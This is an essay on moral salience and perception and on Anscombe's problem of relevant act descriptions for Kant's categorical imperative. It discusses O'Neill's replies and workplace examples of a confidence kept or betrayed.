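# Moral salience and moral perception: how a rule-following agent knows which features of a situation matter

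## What must an agent notice before a moral rule can be applied?

Moral salience and moral perception, topics in ethics and the philosophy of mind, concern what happens before a person reasons about what to do, when some features of a situation strike her as morally important and the rest stay in the background. They bear on any ethics of rules because a moral rule covers a kind of act, such as lying or stealing, and a person has to recognise her particular situation as a case of that kind before the rule can guide her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003), Aristotle thought that character affects this recognition, with cowards overestimating dangers and rash people underestimating them. Much of the modern debate goes back to an objection the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe raised against Immanuel Kant in 1958.

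An ordinary case shows the difficulty. Ruth leaves the office at three. The next morning her manager asks Daniel, who sits next to her, why she left early. Daniel knows she left to go to a clinic. All of the following are true.

- Ruth went to a clinic.
- She told Daniel so herself, and asked him not to pass it on.
- The manager does not know the reason and will believe whatever Daniel tells him.
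- The reply on the tip of Daniel's tongue, that Ruth had to let a plumber in, is false.
- Ruth had finished her work for the day.
- She went without saying goodbye to Daniel, and this hurt him a little.
- The manager puts his question beside the photocopier, at ten past nine.

Two familiar rules bear on what Daniel does next: do not lie, and do not betray confidences. Neither is about clinics, plumbers or managers, so Daniel has to recognize that they apply here. He can apply the first only if he recognizes both that the plumber story is false and that the manager will believe it. He can apply the second only if he remembers what Ruth asked of him. If he forgets her request, he will answer truthfully, keeping the first rule but breaking the second without knowing that it applied. If he remembers the request but thinks of the plumber story only as covering for a friend, he will lie and feel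 loyal. He has reason to look for another reply, such as "You would have to ask her", only when he has all these facts in mind at once.

Even with more information, Daniel would still have to select the features that matter. The Catholic casuists of the Middle Ages, who worked through moral questions case by case, tried to capture every feature of an act by asking where, when, why, how, by what means, to whom and by whom it was done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that complete answers would contain all the act's features, and the morally relevant ones would be a subset. Daniel could answer all seven questions about his reply and list both the photocopier and the confidence without learning which of them matters.

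### Relevance, salience and perception

A feature is *morally relevant* if it bears on what ought to be done, whether or not anyone notices it. Montague (1978) made this idea more exact in *Toward a Theory of Moral Reasoning* by treating relevance as a relation between sentences. He writes pr(s, t) for positive relevance, so pr("x is obligatory", "x is an instance of promise-keeping") means that if an act keeps a promise, that counts towards its being obligatory. He defines negative relevance in terms of positive relevance. A feature counts against an act's being obligatory exactly when it counts towards an obligation to refrain from the act.

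A fact can count towards a conclusion without proving it. For example, the same answer can be truthful, which is a reason to give it, and also give away a confidence, which is a reason to withhold it. When reasons conflict like this, Montague decides between acting and refraining by comparing the consequences. This method is contestable, since many people think they are bound to keep a confidence even when breaking it would do slightly more good, but his account of relevance does not depend on this method.

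A feature is *morally salient* to an agent if it stands out to that agent as mattering morally. Salience, unlike relevance, depends on who is looking. *Virtue and Salience* (Chappell and Yetter-Chappell, 2016) describes salient features as ones that "tug" at the agent's awareness. In the paper's examples, your own child's crying may be more salient to you than another child's, and a refugee's plight may be more salient to you if your family was once in a similar situation.

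A feature of a situation can be relevant without being salient to the agent, and the reverse can also happen. Ruth's request is relevant to what Daniel should say even if he has forgotten it, and a quiet remark from the day before is easy to overlook when his manager is standing in front of him, waiting. Her leaving without a goodbye may be salient to him without being relevant. He may see it as a slight and wrongly conclude that it frees him from any duty to keep her secret.

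People usually sort the relevant from the irrelevant without noticing that they are doing it. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied Paris who had to choose between staying with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, and joining the Free French forces in England. Both claims mattered to him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, he gave no comparable importance to eating French cheese or wearing a uniform, and nobody had to tell him to leave them out.

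According to *The moral psychology of salience* (2022), people often behave badly simply because an important aspect of the situation never became salient to them, even though they made no culpable error in reasoning and did not give in to temptation. Someone can also act well only because they happened not to notice a temptation. In *Moral Perception and Particularity*, Blum (1994) counts the difference between people who see the moral features of their situations and people who miss them among the most important moral differences. He argues that an agent may hold good principles and deliberate with skill, but that it may all be "for naught" if she does not see that the situation is a moral one.

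*Moral perception* is seeing a situation in moral terms without first inferring them. The phrase has a modest use and an ambitious one. In the modest use, a person perceives an ordinary feature that happens to matter morally, such as a wince or an infection. In the ambitious use, she perceives a moral property itself, such as wrongness. Toribio (2024) discusses the same division in terms of attention and content. A morally sensitive person's perceptual system may select certain features for her attention, or her experience may also represent those features as moral. Words such as "callous" and "brave" are hard to assign to either use, because they both describe and evaluate, and people do recognise callousness in clear cases.

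Only the ambitious use is seriously controversial. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* states it as the thesis that sensory experience justifies some moral beliefs without inference. In its example, someone comes home to find a stranger hurting an elderly person for entertainment and immediately believes that this is wrong. The thesis explains how people who have never studied ethics come to have justified moral beliefs, and it treats those beliefs much like the belief that there is a cat in the room. Critics object that wrongness has no characteristic look, and that moral properties may cause nothing, in which case nobody could perceive them. Defenders reply to the causal objection that a chair's brownness may not itself cause anyone's experience, yet the chair's other properties do, and people learn its colour by looking. Another difficulty is that readers seem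 to gain justified moral beliefs from novels, where there is nothing to see except print. Defenders answer that they claim perceptual justification only for some moral beliefs. In *Moral Perception Defended*, Audi (2015) accepts that there are moral properties to perceive but warns against expecting moral perception to be exactly like seeing everyday objects in normal light.

The clinic case needs only the modest use of "perception", and it stretches even that. Ruth's request matters most, but Daniel can't see or hear it in the moment. He has to remember it and understand that a question about her afternoon bears on it. "Perception" in this debate therefore includes a good deal of memory and understanding, which a rule-follower needs whether or not wrongness itself can be perceived.

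### The categorical imperative as a test of maxims

The need to notice things first is especially awkward for Kant, because he offers a single test for every act. The test applies to a *maxim*, the principle that an agent acts on, which usually takes the form "in circumstances C, I will do A in order to achieve E". Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) holds that people should act only on maxims that they could at the same time will as universal laws. This is the categorical imperative, so called because it binds people whatever they happen to want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, which follows readings by Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, lays it out as a procedure, the *CI procedure*.

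1. State the maxim.
2. Imagine it as a universal law of nature, so that everyone in circumstances C does A as a matter of necessity.
3. Ask whether anyone could act on the maxim in such a world. If the idea makes no sense, the maxim involves a *contradiction in conception*, and the agent has a perfect duty not to act on it, which means a duty that allows no exceptions to suit her inclinations.
4. If the world is conceivable, ask whether a rational agent could will to act on the maxim in it. If not, the maxim involves a *contradiction in the will*, and the agent has an imperfect duty, which leaves her some choice about when and how far to act.

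A maxim that gets through all four steps is permissible to act on.

Kant's best-known example is a man who needs money and knows that he cannot repay a loan, but also that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay it by a fixed date. His maxim is roughly that when he is short of money, he will borrow and promise to repay, though he knows he never will, to get out of trouble. If this maxim were a law of nature, everybody in need of money would make such promises, and everybody would know it. Lenders would not believe the promises, so nobody could get a loan by making them. The man's plan depends on lenders believing him, so he cannot coherently conceive of it working in a world where everybody follows his maxim, and the maxim fails at step three.

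Kant condemns the maxim of a person who makes a false promise because it depends on a practice that it would destroy if it were a universal law. His objection does not rest on the bad results of false promises. He considers the worry that a liar may lose other people's trust, but sets it aside as a matter of prudence.

Kant's example for step four is a comfortable man who resolves never to help anyone in distress. A world of such people is conceivable, and humanity could survive in it. But the man cannot rationally will that world, because he may one day need help himself, and under his own law he could have no hope of getting it.

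In both examples, the procedure starts from a maxim that someone has already formulated. The borrower has included his inability to repay in his description of what he is doing. Kant gives him "conscience enough" to ask whether the promise is right, so he has already noticed a moral question before the test begins. As Vaccarino Bremner (2022) puts the problem in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, the categorical imperative can determine whether maxims are permissible only once someone has formulated them, and by then the agent has factored in the relevant features. If Daniel has forgotten Ruth's request, the maxim he tests is something like "when my manager asks me a simple question, I will answer truthfully in order to be helpful". This maxim passes easily, and he betrays Ruth even though the procedure worked correctly on what he gave it.

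Kant recognized this early in the *Groundwork*, where he says that moral laws require "a power of judgment sharpened through experience", partly to distinguish the cases in which they apply. Yet he later claims that someone with no experience of the world can work out what to do just by asking whether his maxim could become a universal law. The two remarks are consistent if the agent needs experience to form the maxim but not to test it. In that case, the test is easy only because the agent has already done the harder work of forming the maxim.

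O'Neill treats that earlier work as a preliminary. She grants that someone who does not notice bullying cannot consider whether to stop it, but says that an observer who does notice must still decide what to do. Vaccarino Bremner replies that seeing an exchange as bullying, where another observer sees teasing, already suggests that the right response is to step in. The clinic case supports this reply. Once Daniel sees answering the manager as giving away Ruth's secret, he has little left to decide except how to phrase his refusal.

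Kant also states the categorical imperative as the *Formula of Humanity*, which requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, always at the same time as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he means the capacity to set and pursue ends through reason. A passenger may therefore use a taxi driver's services on terms the driver could agree to, but a borrower may not get a loan by making a false promise, because the lender cannot share the end that the promise serves. Many philosophers find this version more intuitive than the test of universal law. Like that test, however, Daniel can't apply it until he notices that he received the information he is about to hand over on a condition.

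Giving up Kant's theory would not remove the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies one theory that might not require agents to spot moral issues, a utilitarianism on which every choice presents the same task of producing the most utility. It suggests that Jeremy Bentham may have held this view. John Stuart Mill's more plausible version lets people follow ordinary moral rules most of the time, but they must recognise when those rules lead them astray. Even an agent who treated every choice as a utility calculation would have to think of Ruth's embarrassment before assigning it a value.

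### Three questions about noticing

"How does Daniel know what matters here?" combines three questions. One is which features matter, and whether general principles determine this. Montague argues that they do, because nobody could recognise a relevant feature without already believing that some features are relevant and others are not. Particularists deny that moral reasons depend on general principles.

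How an agent comes to notice the features that count is a separate question about training, attention and habit. The American philosopher Barbara Herman addresses it with her "rules of moral salience", which people absorb as they grow up.

Explaining why an agent selects certain features of a situation does not justify the selection. Daniel may remember Ruth's request at the right moment because his parents taught him to keep secrets, but that does not show that they taught him well. Someone with a different upbringing might have learned just as thoroughly that a manager's question comes before a friend's privacy.

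## What is Anscombe's problem of relevant descriptions?

Anscombe objects to Kant in two sentences of *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). She writes that he was so strict about lying that "it never occurred to him" that a lie might be relevantly described as anything but "a lie", for example as "a lie in such-and-such circumstances". She concludes that his test of maxims is "useless without stipulations" about which descriptions of an act are relevant.

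Anscombe is a little hard on Kant. The usual form of a maxim includes circumstances, and the borrower in Kant's example includes his need for money and his inability to repay. But Kant gives no rule for deciding which circumstances to include, and he doesn't seem to have believed that any could excuse a lie. In a 1797 essay, he argued that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is.

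Anscombe objects to how John Stuart Mill would have an agent judge acts such as murder and theft. As she reads him, an agent whose act falls under exactly one principle supported by utility should follow that principle. She should calculate the act's particular consequences only if it falls under no such principle or under several that conflict. Anscombe replies that an act that falls under one of these principles can nearly always be redescribed so that it falls under others. A case from later in her paper shows how, though she uses it for another purpose. The only way to divert a flood is to cause an explosion with someone else's machine, which the explosion will destroy. Using the machine can be described both as destroying another man's property and as protecting people from a flood. Mill's agent now has two conflicting principles and must calculate, although the principle against theft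 was supposed to make that unnecessary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *G. E. M. Anscombe* notes that she never says whether she took Mill for a rule-utilitarian, someone who judges acts by rules and rules by their utility, but her objection depends only on the two-step procedure she attributes to him.

### One act under many descriptions

Both complaints draw on an idea that Anscombe had set out in *Intention* (1957). She argues that an act is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, where "Why?" is a request for the agent's reason. The question does not apply if the agent can truthfully answer, "I was not aware I was doing that."

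The same act can be intentional under one description and not under another. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention* reprints a passage about a man sawing a plank. He is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks, making a squeaky noise and producing a lot of sawdust. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith, even though sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same act.

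Anscombe's best-known case is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison. The house is home to party chiefs and their families. The chiefs control a great state, are exterminating the Jews, and may be planning a world war. The poisoner expects good men to take power once the chiefs are dead, and he has explained all this to the man at the pump. Meanwhile, the man's arm moves up and down, his muscles contract, the pump clicks rhythmically, and his arm casts a shadow on a rockery that looks like a face from one spot. Anscombe asks what the man is doing.

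Anscombe answers that he is performing one act rather than a dozen, and that asking "Why?" picks out some of its descriptions and puts them in order. He is moving his arm to pump, pumping to fill the house's water supply, and filling it to poison the people who live there. In this series, which Anscombe calls the A–D order, each description gives the intention with which he does what the previous one describes. The clicking and the shadow do not belong to the series, because he has no purpose in producing them and may not know about them.

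Anscombe also considers a man who knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. That kind of answer would not make the poisoning intentional, so she has to ask whether people can settle what their intentions are just by saying so.

The question had a practical side for Anscombe in 1956, when she opposed Oxford University's decision to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, one defence she answered was that Truman had not really killed anybody and had merely signed a piece of paper. He had signed a piece of paper, but in her view he had also chosen to kill innocent people as a means to his ends, which is always murder.

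### The objection in premises

Anscombe does not set out her objection to Kant step by step, but it needs something like the following.

1. Every act has many true descriptions.
2. The CI procedure tests maxims, and a maxim contains only some of the true descriptions of an act and its circumstances.
3. Different true descriptions of the same act can yield maxims that receive different verdicts.
4. Nothing in the CI procedure settles which true descriptions belong in the maxim.
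5. If a test gives different verdicts on the same act under different descriptions, and nothing settles which description to use, the test gives no verdict on the act.
6. Therefore, unless something outside the CI procedure settles which descriptions are relevant, the procedure gives no verdict on such acts.

Anscombe concludes only that Kant's rule is useless *without* stipulations, so a Kantian who can supply them and say where they come from has answered her. The plank and pump examples make premise 1 hard to deny, and premise 2 is part of Kant's own theory. Kantians mostly contest premise 3, which can be checked directly, and premise 4. Against premise 4, they can say that the maxim to test is the one the agent is really acting on, so which maxim to test depends on the agent's intention.

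### Three maxims for one lie

Suppose Daniel tells his manager that Ruth had to let a plumber in. Here are three maxims that fit what he does.

- The plain maxim: when my manager asks where a colleague has been, I will make something up, in order to have him believe me and drop the subject.
- The loaded maxim: when Martin Hale asks me beside the photocopier, at ten past nine on Wednesday 12 March, why Ruth left at three, I will tell him that she had to let a plumber in, in order to have him believe me and drop the subject.
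- The kind maxim: when a friend's private business may come out, I will protect her privacy, in order to spare her embarrassment.

To run the procedure, Daniel needs to know what counts as a contradiction. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* uses the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard's standard, by which a maxim contradicts itself if the act would stop achieving its purpose once everybody did it. Korsgaard notes in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* that Kant also asks the agent to imagine a world that she belongs to, so Daniel has to picture himself telling his story there.

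The plain maxim fails because if everyone made something up when a manager asked about a colleague, managers would know it, and Daniel's manager would not believe the plumber story.

The kind maxim passes the test. Daniel can easily imagine a world in which everyone protects their friends' privacy, and he can will it too, since he has secrets of his own. A Kantian may object that this maxim leaves out that Daniel protects Ruth by saying something false. It does, but it also leaves out that he speaks in English and uses seven words, and no one objects to those omissions. A Kantian who insists on including the falsehood but not the word count already has a view about which of them is relevant, and that view did not come from the test.

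The loaded maxim seems to pass as well, because only one conversation in history fits it, and one lie does not destroy the trust between managers and their staff. Philosophers call a wrong act that passes in this way a *false positive*. Richard McCarty, on a teaching page for East Carolina University, denies that such a maxim passes. He discusses an example from Allen Wood in which a man resolves to make a lying promise to Hildreth Milton Flitcraft on Tuesday, August 21. McCarty argues that a universal law is everyone's maxim, including Flitcraft's, so Flitcraft would be as wary of lending on that date as the borrower is keen to borrow. By the same reasoning, Martin Hale would know not to believe what he hears at the photocopier at ten past nine.

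This works against details that the victim can observe, but not against hidden ones. Suppose Daniel's maxim is to lie to his manager whenever he has a stone in his left shoe. If that were a universal law and everyone knew it, managers still wouldn't know who had a stone in their shoe, and few people would have one at any given moment. Managers would therefore go on believing most of what they heard, and Daniel's lie would work.

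McCarty replies separately to maxims with conditions about who the agent is. In an example from Paul Guyer, a man resolves to rob banks if he is red-haired and his name is Ignatz MacGillicuddy. McCarty says that such a condition adds nothing because the agent always meets it, and that he might as well add "if a = a". This reply does not cover Daniel's case either, because he does not always have a stone in his shoe.

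The more promising reply is that nobody really has such maxims. Course notes from Pomona College report that Henry Allison, in a 2011 commentary on Kant, takes a maxim to be a general policy that someone consciously adopts, not a decision about one action. This answers the stone example. It is less convincing for Daniel's case, since he might well think of his lie as a single exception. The notes mention a student's similar point that people who misbehave often tell themselves it is "just this once".

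### Harmless acts that fail

There are also *false negatives*, harmless acts whose maxims fail. One of Allison's examples is a maxim of playing tennis at ten on Sunday mornings because the courts are not crowded then. If everyone did this, the courts would be packed, so by Korsgaard's standard the maxim contradicts itself. McCarty (2015), in *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative*, gives the example of someone who plans to withdraw all his savings on April 15th. In 1975 Onora O'Neill, then publishing as Onora Nell, discussed a collector who buys clockwork trains and never sells them. If nobody sold any, he couldn't buy any.

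These cases show that a Kantian has to choose which description of an act to test. Requiring the act to pass under *every* true description would forbid the tennis, along with much else that people do because others are doing something different. If the act had to pass under only *one* true description, the kind maxim would be enough to license Daniel's lie.

Kantians have proposed several ways of rewriting the innocent maxims. Allison says that the tennis and train maxims are too specific to be genuine. On his teaching page, McCarty divides the collector's maxim into two, buying trains and never selling them, and tests each separately. Everyone could buy trains, and everyone could refrain from selling them, so both parts pass. He infers that the combination is permissible unless the relation between the parts makes it wrong, as it would if the seller had made the collector promise to resell.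 In his article, he recommends adding conditional clauses to some maxims, so that the tennis player's might become "I will play on Sunday at ten if the courts are free". He claims that such changes don't lead the test to permit wrong acts in other cases.

But a dishonest borrower could try the same repair. His maxim might be to make false promises as long as enough other people keep theirs for lenders to stay trusting. Both he and the tennis player depend on other people behaving differently, so a condition of this form does not by itself separate them. Wieland, who also uses the tennis example, offers a better distinction. People who coordinate innocently care about what others prefer, such as whether to play now or later, and act accordingly, while free riders do not. The borrower needs lenders to trust him but ignores whether they would agree to lend on his real terms.

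I think that is the right diagnosis of the difference.

But an agent can use it only if her maxim includes other people's preferences, and she will leave them out if she hasn't noticed that they matter.

### Whose description, how detailed, and what must it include?

The phrase "relevant description" covers three different problems, and a solution to one can leave the others untouched.

O'Neill (2004), in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, asks whether to assess an act under the description the agent intends, one that others find salient, or one that nobody has noted. Daniel would correctly say that he was covering for a friend, and his manager, if he found out, would correctly say that Daniel had lied to him.

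Another question is how detailed the description should be. The loaded maxim's trouble is its level of detail, which Allison addresses by requiring maxims to be general policies. But the plain maxim and the kind maxim are both general policies, and they still receive opposite verdicts. One mentions the falsehood and the other doesn't, so the question they raise is which features a description must include.

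Retellings of the pump case show how easily a relevant feature can be left out. O'Neill's version ends with the man "dispatching a group of war criminals", and God and the Good Life lists "poisoning a houseful of murderous Nazis" among the descriptions of his act. Neither phrase mentions that in Anscombe's original the chiefs' families live in the house and drink the same water. A reader who knew the case only from these phrases would judge it without knowing the families were there.

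### Does the problem affect only Kant and Mill?

O'Neill, who studied with Anscombe in the early 1960s, accepts that acts have many true descriptions but doubts that this is a problem only for modern moral philosophy. If it is a problem, she argues, it affects every approach to ethics except radical forms of particularism that claim not to view acts under descriptions. She asks why it should be fatal to Kant's ethics but not to Aristotle's or to what Anscombe calls the Hebrew-Christian ethic, which forbids certain kinds of act whatever the consequences. To obey a prohibition on treachery, people must also be able to recognise it.

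O'Neill's point clearly holds for a utilitarian who follows rules, as Mill's utilitarian does. It holds less directly for one who calculates every time, because an act has the same total consequences under every description. O'Neill suggests that this is why Anscombe thought modern moral philosophy so readily becomes consequentialist, because people who cannot tell which description reveals an act's intrinsic character will judge it by its results. Even so, a utilitarian who calculates will get the wrong total if he considers Ruth's embarrassment but overlooks that she will lose a colleague she can confide in.

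The problem is plainer for Aristotelians. Anscombe recommends that philosophers stop asking whether an act is "morally wrong" and ask whether it is untruthful, unchaste or unjust, and she says the answer would sometimes be clear at once. The plumber story is clearly untruthful, but it is also loyal, and Daniel cannot tell from the list of virtues which description should determine what he says.

Anscombe has an answer for the gravest cases, where a single true description is enough to rule out an act. She holds that it is intrinsically unjust to have a man judicially punished for something he clearly has not done. As long as that description is true of an act, no further circumstance can make the act just, so she doesn't have to choose among its true descriptions. In the same way, she can grant that Truman signed a piece of paper and still call him a murderer.

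Her answer does not extend to ordinary cases. Failing to pay a debt, breaking a contract and taking someone's property are normally unjust, but not always, as the flood example shows. She says people must decide such cases "according to what's reasonable", and that in principle nobody can give a standard for this beyond a few examples. She may well be right, but if Aristotelians may rely on judgement and examples here, it is hard to see why Kantians may not do the same when they formulate maxims.

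### Would a better philosophy of psychology help?

Anscombe thought that moral philosophy should wait for an adequate "philosophy of psychology". She meant an analysis of concepts such as action, intention, pleasure and wanting, including an account of how motives and intentions affect the description of what someone does. She did not mean experiments, to which O'Neill remembers her as markedly hostile. O'Neill presumes that Anscombe would have defended the older ethics by saying that it had such a philosophy and its modern rivals did not, but finds no argument in the paper that establishes this. Anscombe did much of the work on action and intention herself, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she never arrived at an adequate account of virtue or human flourishing.

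In *Anscombe on the Philosophy of Psychology as Propaedeutic to Moral Philosophy*, Cremaschi considers relevant descriptions Anscombe's most promising positive idea, but thinks her preoccupation with Kant and consequentialism kept her from making full use of it. In his view, the idea gives judgement a central role in ethics, so she rediscovered something Kantian without realising it.

Anscombe's work on intention does help settle whose description of an action counts. It explains why nobody should judge a man pumping water for the shadow he casts on a rockery. It also rules out a self-deception she despised, in which a bomber tells himself that he intends only some innocent result and that the deaths are accidental. His intention depends on what he is doing and why, and he cannot change it by thinking a different thought as he acts.

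Anscombe's account of intention helps much less in identifying which features matter. Once the shadow and the clicking are excluded, the man at the pump is still moving his arm, filling a cistern and poisoning a household, and he may also be trying to put good men in power. The A–D order shows how these descriptions are related as means and ends, but not which of them anyone should judge him by. An account of intention might establish whether the families' deaths are part of his plan or a side effect he foresees. Anscombe thinks this distinction is very important because she already holds that choosing to kill innocent people is wrong whatever the purpose, a moral conviction that an analysis of intention does not supply.

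Anscombe's remarks on facts and descriptions give another reason for caution. If she orders potatoes, and the grocer delivers them and sends a bill, in normal circumstances she owes him money. But exceptional circumstances can always make a difference, and she says no theory can provide for all of them, because someone can always imagine a further context that changes the meaning of the rest. If that is true of owing money for potatoes, a philosophy of psychology is unlikely to produce complete instructions for recognising a lie or a betrayal.

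Things the agent overlooks also pose a difficulty. Suppose Daniel has forgotten Ruth's request and tells his manager about the clinic. If asked why he is betraying her confidence, he could truthfully reply that he was not aware he was doing that. By Anscombe's criterion the betrayal is not intentional, so a complete list of the descriptions under which he acted intentionally would omit the one that matters most to Ruth.

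## Does the agent's own intention settle which description counts?

In *Acting on Principle* (first published in 1975), O'Neill answers Anscombe by denying that agents choose the description. An agent has to test the maxim he is actually acting on. He can be mistaken about that maxim, or lie about it, but he can't pick it, because it depends on what he intends. In an introduction added in 2013, she recalls coming to Kant after losing faith in rational choice theory, which assumes that someone can list all of an agent's options. She thought this assumption was open to the same worry about descriptions.

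As she states it in the chapter *The problem of relevant act descriptions* (2013), the difficulty arises only when some of the principles that truly describe an act and its agent pass the test and others fail. Someone then has to say which principle to assess.

Other philosophers had proposed tests like Kant's without saying this. Milkman's dissertation, *The Problem of Relevant Descriptions* (1979), examines O'Neill's book at length and reviews her criticisms of two of these tests. Marcus Singer's test is to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. If everyone ate at Joe's at six o'clock, most people would go hungry, so it seems that nobody may eat there at six. Singer replied that his argument does not apply when a description includes an arbitrary time or place, but he had no general way of telling which details are arbitrary. R. M. Hare's test is whether someone would accept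 her moral judgement for everybody in relevantly similar circumstances. It does not settle which of the many judgements she could make about an act she should test.

In *A solution to the problem of relevant descriptions* (2013), O'Neill thinks Kant does better because he says which principle to assess. She defines a maxim as "the principle of a particular rational agent at a particular time", and says every voluntary act has one. Of Kant's formulas, she uses only universal law, because the implications of a formal test are easier to work out, so if it leads nowhere, it should be possible to show that.

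People often act on several maxims at once. In one of O'Neill's examples, a man raises a gun, fires it and kills an enemy, and he intends all three. She replies that he should test every maxim he acts on, including those for the parts of his act as well as the whole. So the kind maxim that seemed to license Daniel's lie is not enough to permit it. Daniel intends to protect Ruth's privacy, but he also intends to make something up and have his manager believe it, so he has to test that too, and it fails. He doesn't have to test his use of seven words, because he did not intend to use seven. Milkman asks what happens when someone has a duty to do the whole and a duty not to do one of its parts. Daniel can avoid this conflict by finding a reply that isn't a lie, but nothing in O'Neill's account guarantees that everyone can avoid such conflicts.

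### Maxims made up to pass

Ignatz MacGillycuddy, the red-haired bank robber McCarty takes from Guyer, also appears in O'Neill's book. O'Neill first explains why an ordinary robber's maxim fails. Someone who intends to rob a bank also intends whatever the robbery needs to succeed, such as not being interrupted. If everyone short of money robbed banks, the banks would take precautions, and robbers could no longer count on being left alone. The robber would then will both that robbery be easy for him and a world in which it is hard. But Ignatz plans to rob a bank exactly northeast of his house at five o'clock on Thursday, and he can will without contradiction that every red-haired Ignatz MacGillycuddy with a bank in that position do the same.

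O'Neill answers that a detail belongs in an agent's maxim only if the agent really makes the act depend on it. One way to check is to ask whether Ignatz would call off the robbery if the bank turned out to lie due north. If he wouldn't, the compass bearing is not part of his maxim, however carefully he recites it. The stone in Daniel's left shoe is not part of his maxim either, since he would have told the plumber story without it. O'Neill also limits which background facts an agent may assume. An embezzler may assume that nobody will catch him only if he also assumes that nobody will catch anyone else who embezzles.

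O'Neill's reply works against people who invent a maxim afterwards to excuse themselves, but it works less well against people whose maxims really are narrow. Milkman imagines someone who intends to make only one false promise in his life. If everybody did that, he suggests, promises might be more reliable than they are now. As long as the man truly would not make a second one, however hard pressed, the restriction is part of his maxim and O'Neill has to accept it. She believes that honest agents generally will not claim such specific maxims. That may well be true, but it is a guess about people, not a feature of the test. Her reply also does not resolve the tennis player's case, because the awkward maxim really is his.

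Milkman calls the position "deontic egoism", the view that a description is morally relevant because it is in my maxim. He says it would let a murderer claim that the relevant description of his act was "Done at 3 P.M." This is unfair to O'Neill, because the murderer's claim about his maxim is false if he would have killed just as readily at 4 P.M. Milkman's better point is that the agent is often badly placed to describe his own situation, because he is too close to it, prejudiced, or drunk.

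### A manager who means well

Martin Hale, Daniel's manager, opens the Monday meeting by putting a page of Ruth's latest report on the screen and going through its mistakes. He is cheerful about it, and a few people laugh. Ruth says nothing for the rest of the hour. Martin wants the team to learn from the mistakes, and it has not occurred to him that he is humiliating her. He noticed her silence and took it for concentration.

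Martin's maxim is something like "when someone's work contains an instructive mistake, I will go through it with the whole team so that everyone learns from it". If everybody did this, teams would still learn from mistakes, so there is no contradiction in conception. He can also will that everybody do this, since he would be quite happy to see his own mistakes on the screen, so the maxim passes.

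O'Neill's rule excluded the compass bearing because Ignatz's plan did not depend on it, and it excludes Ruth's humiliation for the same reason. Martin would have done exactly the same if she had laughed along, so her humiliation is not part of what he intends. The rule stops agents from adding convenient details to their maxims, but it also excludes whatever they have failed to notice.

O'Neill anticipated this kind of case. She accepts that ignorance, bias and self-deception can give people maxims that do not fit their situations, and she responds by separating *contexts of action*, where someone must decide what to do, from *contexts of assessment*, where someone looks at an act from outside. A person who is deciding can only review the facts, consider how far to trust his informants and proceed attentively, because "agents are not simultaneously their own spectators". Daniel, watching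 from across the table, can do more, and so can Martin when he thinks about the meeting that evening. O'Neill concludes that Kant's theory of right shows people "how to decide rightly rather than whether acts are right". She admits that she has no generally applicable criterion for selecting the relevant description of an act, but says she regards this lack "with some detachment" because contexts of decision and action matter most in moral life.

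Milkman thinks this gives up most of what Kant's theory was for. If the theory requires only that people choose their descriptions honestly, any honestly chosen description is as good as any other, and the theory avoids the problem without solving it. He is too harsh about decisions, because no theory can get Martin to act on something he has not seen. But he is right about Ruth. Martin has humiliated her, however conscientiously he decided, and the test as O'Neill uses it can't explain why that was wrong.

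Even as advice for making decisions, "be careful" helps less than it seems to. Martin could double-check every correction and look into the credentials of whoever told him that teams learn best this way, without giving any thought to Ruth. To be careful about the right thing, he would already have to find her feelings salient.

O'Neill can still give Martin some credit. On her reading of Kant, an act's moral worth depends on the ends the agent strives for, not on whether he achieves them or picks sensible means. Helping other people with their aims can be such an end. Milkman accepts that misdescribing a situation does not damage moral worth, but he thinks this shows little about Kant, because a defender of any motive-based moral theory can say that someone meant well.

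In a different version of the case, Martin dislikes Ruth and enjoys watching her squirm, but he tells himself that he is teaching the team. O'Neill's position is much stronger here, because the maxim Martin recites is not the one he is acting on. One sign of this is that when people he likes make instructive mistakes, he mentions the mistakes in private. His real maxim is closer to "when someone I dislike makes a mistake, I will show it to everyone, to take them down a peg", and he would find it hard to will that the people who dislike *him* do the same.

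Daniel could work that out after a few Mondays. But Martin has to run the test before the meeting, and he will run it on the maxim he believes he has. O'Neill doesn't think people can ever be sure that they are acting from duty rather than from some hidden inclination. She says that Kant asks them only to try to act from duty. That is a reasonable demand, but it doesn't help Martin find his real maxim.

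Self-deception is therefore the easier case for O'Neill, at least when someone other than the agent does the assessing. An observer who could read both men's minds would find that the self-deceived man's maxim fails the test. The well-meaning man's maxim would pass, so the observer would have to look at Ruth to discover that anything was wrong.

### Judging an act that does not exist yet

In her later work, O'Neill argues that the problem of relevant descriptions rests on confusing two kinds of judgment. One of these, theoretical judgment, starts from something that already exists. Someone looking at a bird, for example, may ask whether it is a chaffinch, which Kant calls determinant judgment, or try to work out what sort of bird it is with no particular species in mind, which he calls reflective judgment.

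While Daniel is wondering what to tell his manager, there is no reply yet for him to describe. In a 2018 passage that Vaccarino Bremner quotes, O'Neill says that practical judgment has to take place "before the relevant particular exists". The man at the pump is already pumping, so his act has many true descriptions and a spectator can ask which of them matters. Daniel still has to produce an act that satisfies the principles he cares about. He wants a reply that is truthful and keeps Ruth's secret, and "You would have to ask her" does both. He does not have to rank everything that will be true of the reply once he has given it. O'Neill writes in her 2013 introduction that in 1975 she already saw principles as guiding action by "shaping or forming it".

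This explains how people act on principle without surveying endless descriptions. It works less well for the circumstances that a maxim mentions, which usually exist before the act. Ruth made her request yesterday, for example, and her report is already on the screen. Daniel and Martin have to describe the request and the report correctly before they can shape an act to suit them, so the old problem remains for circumstances.

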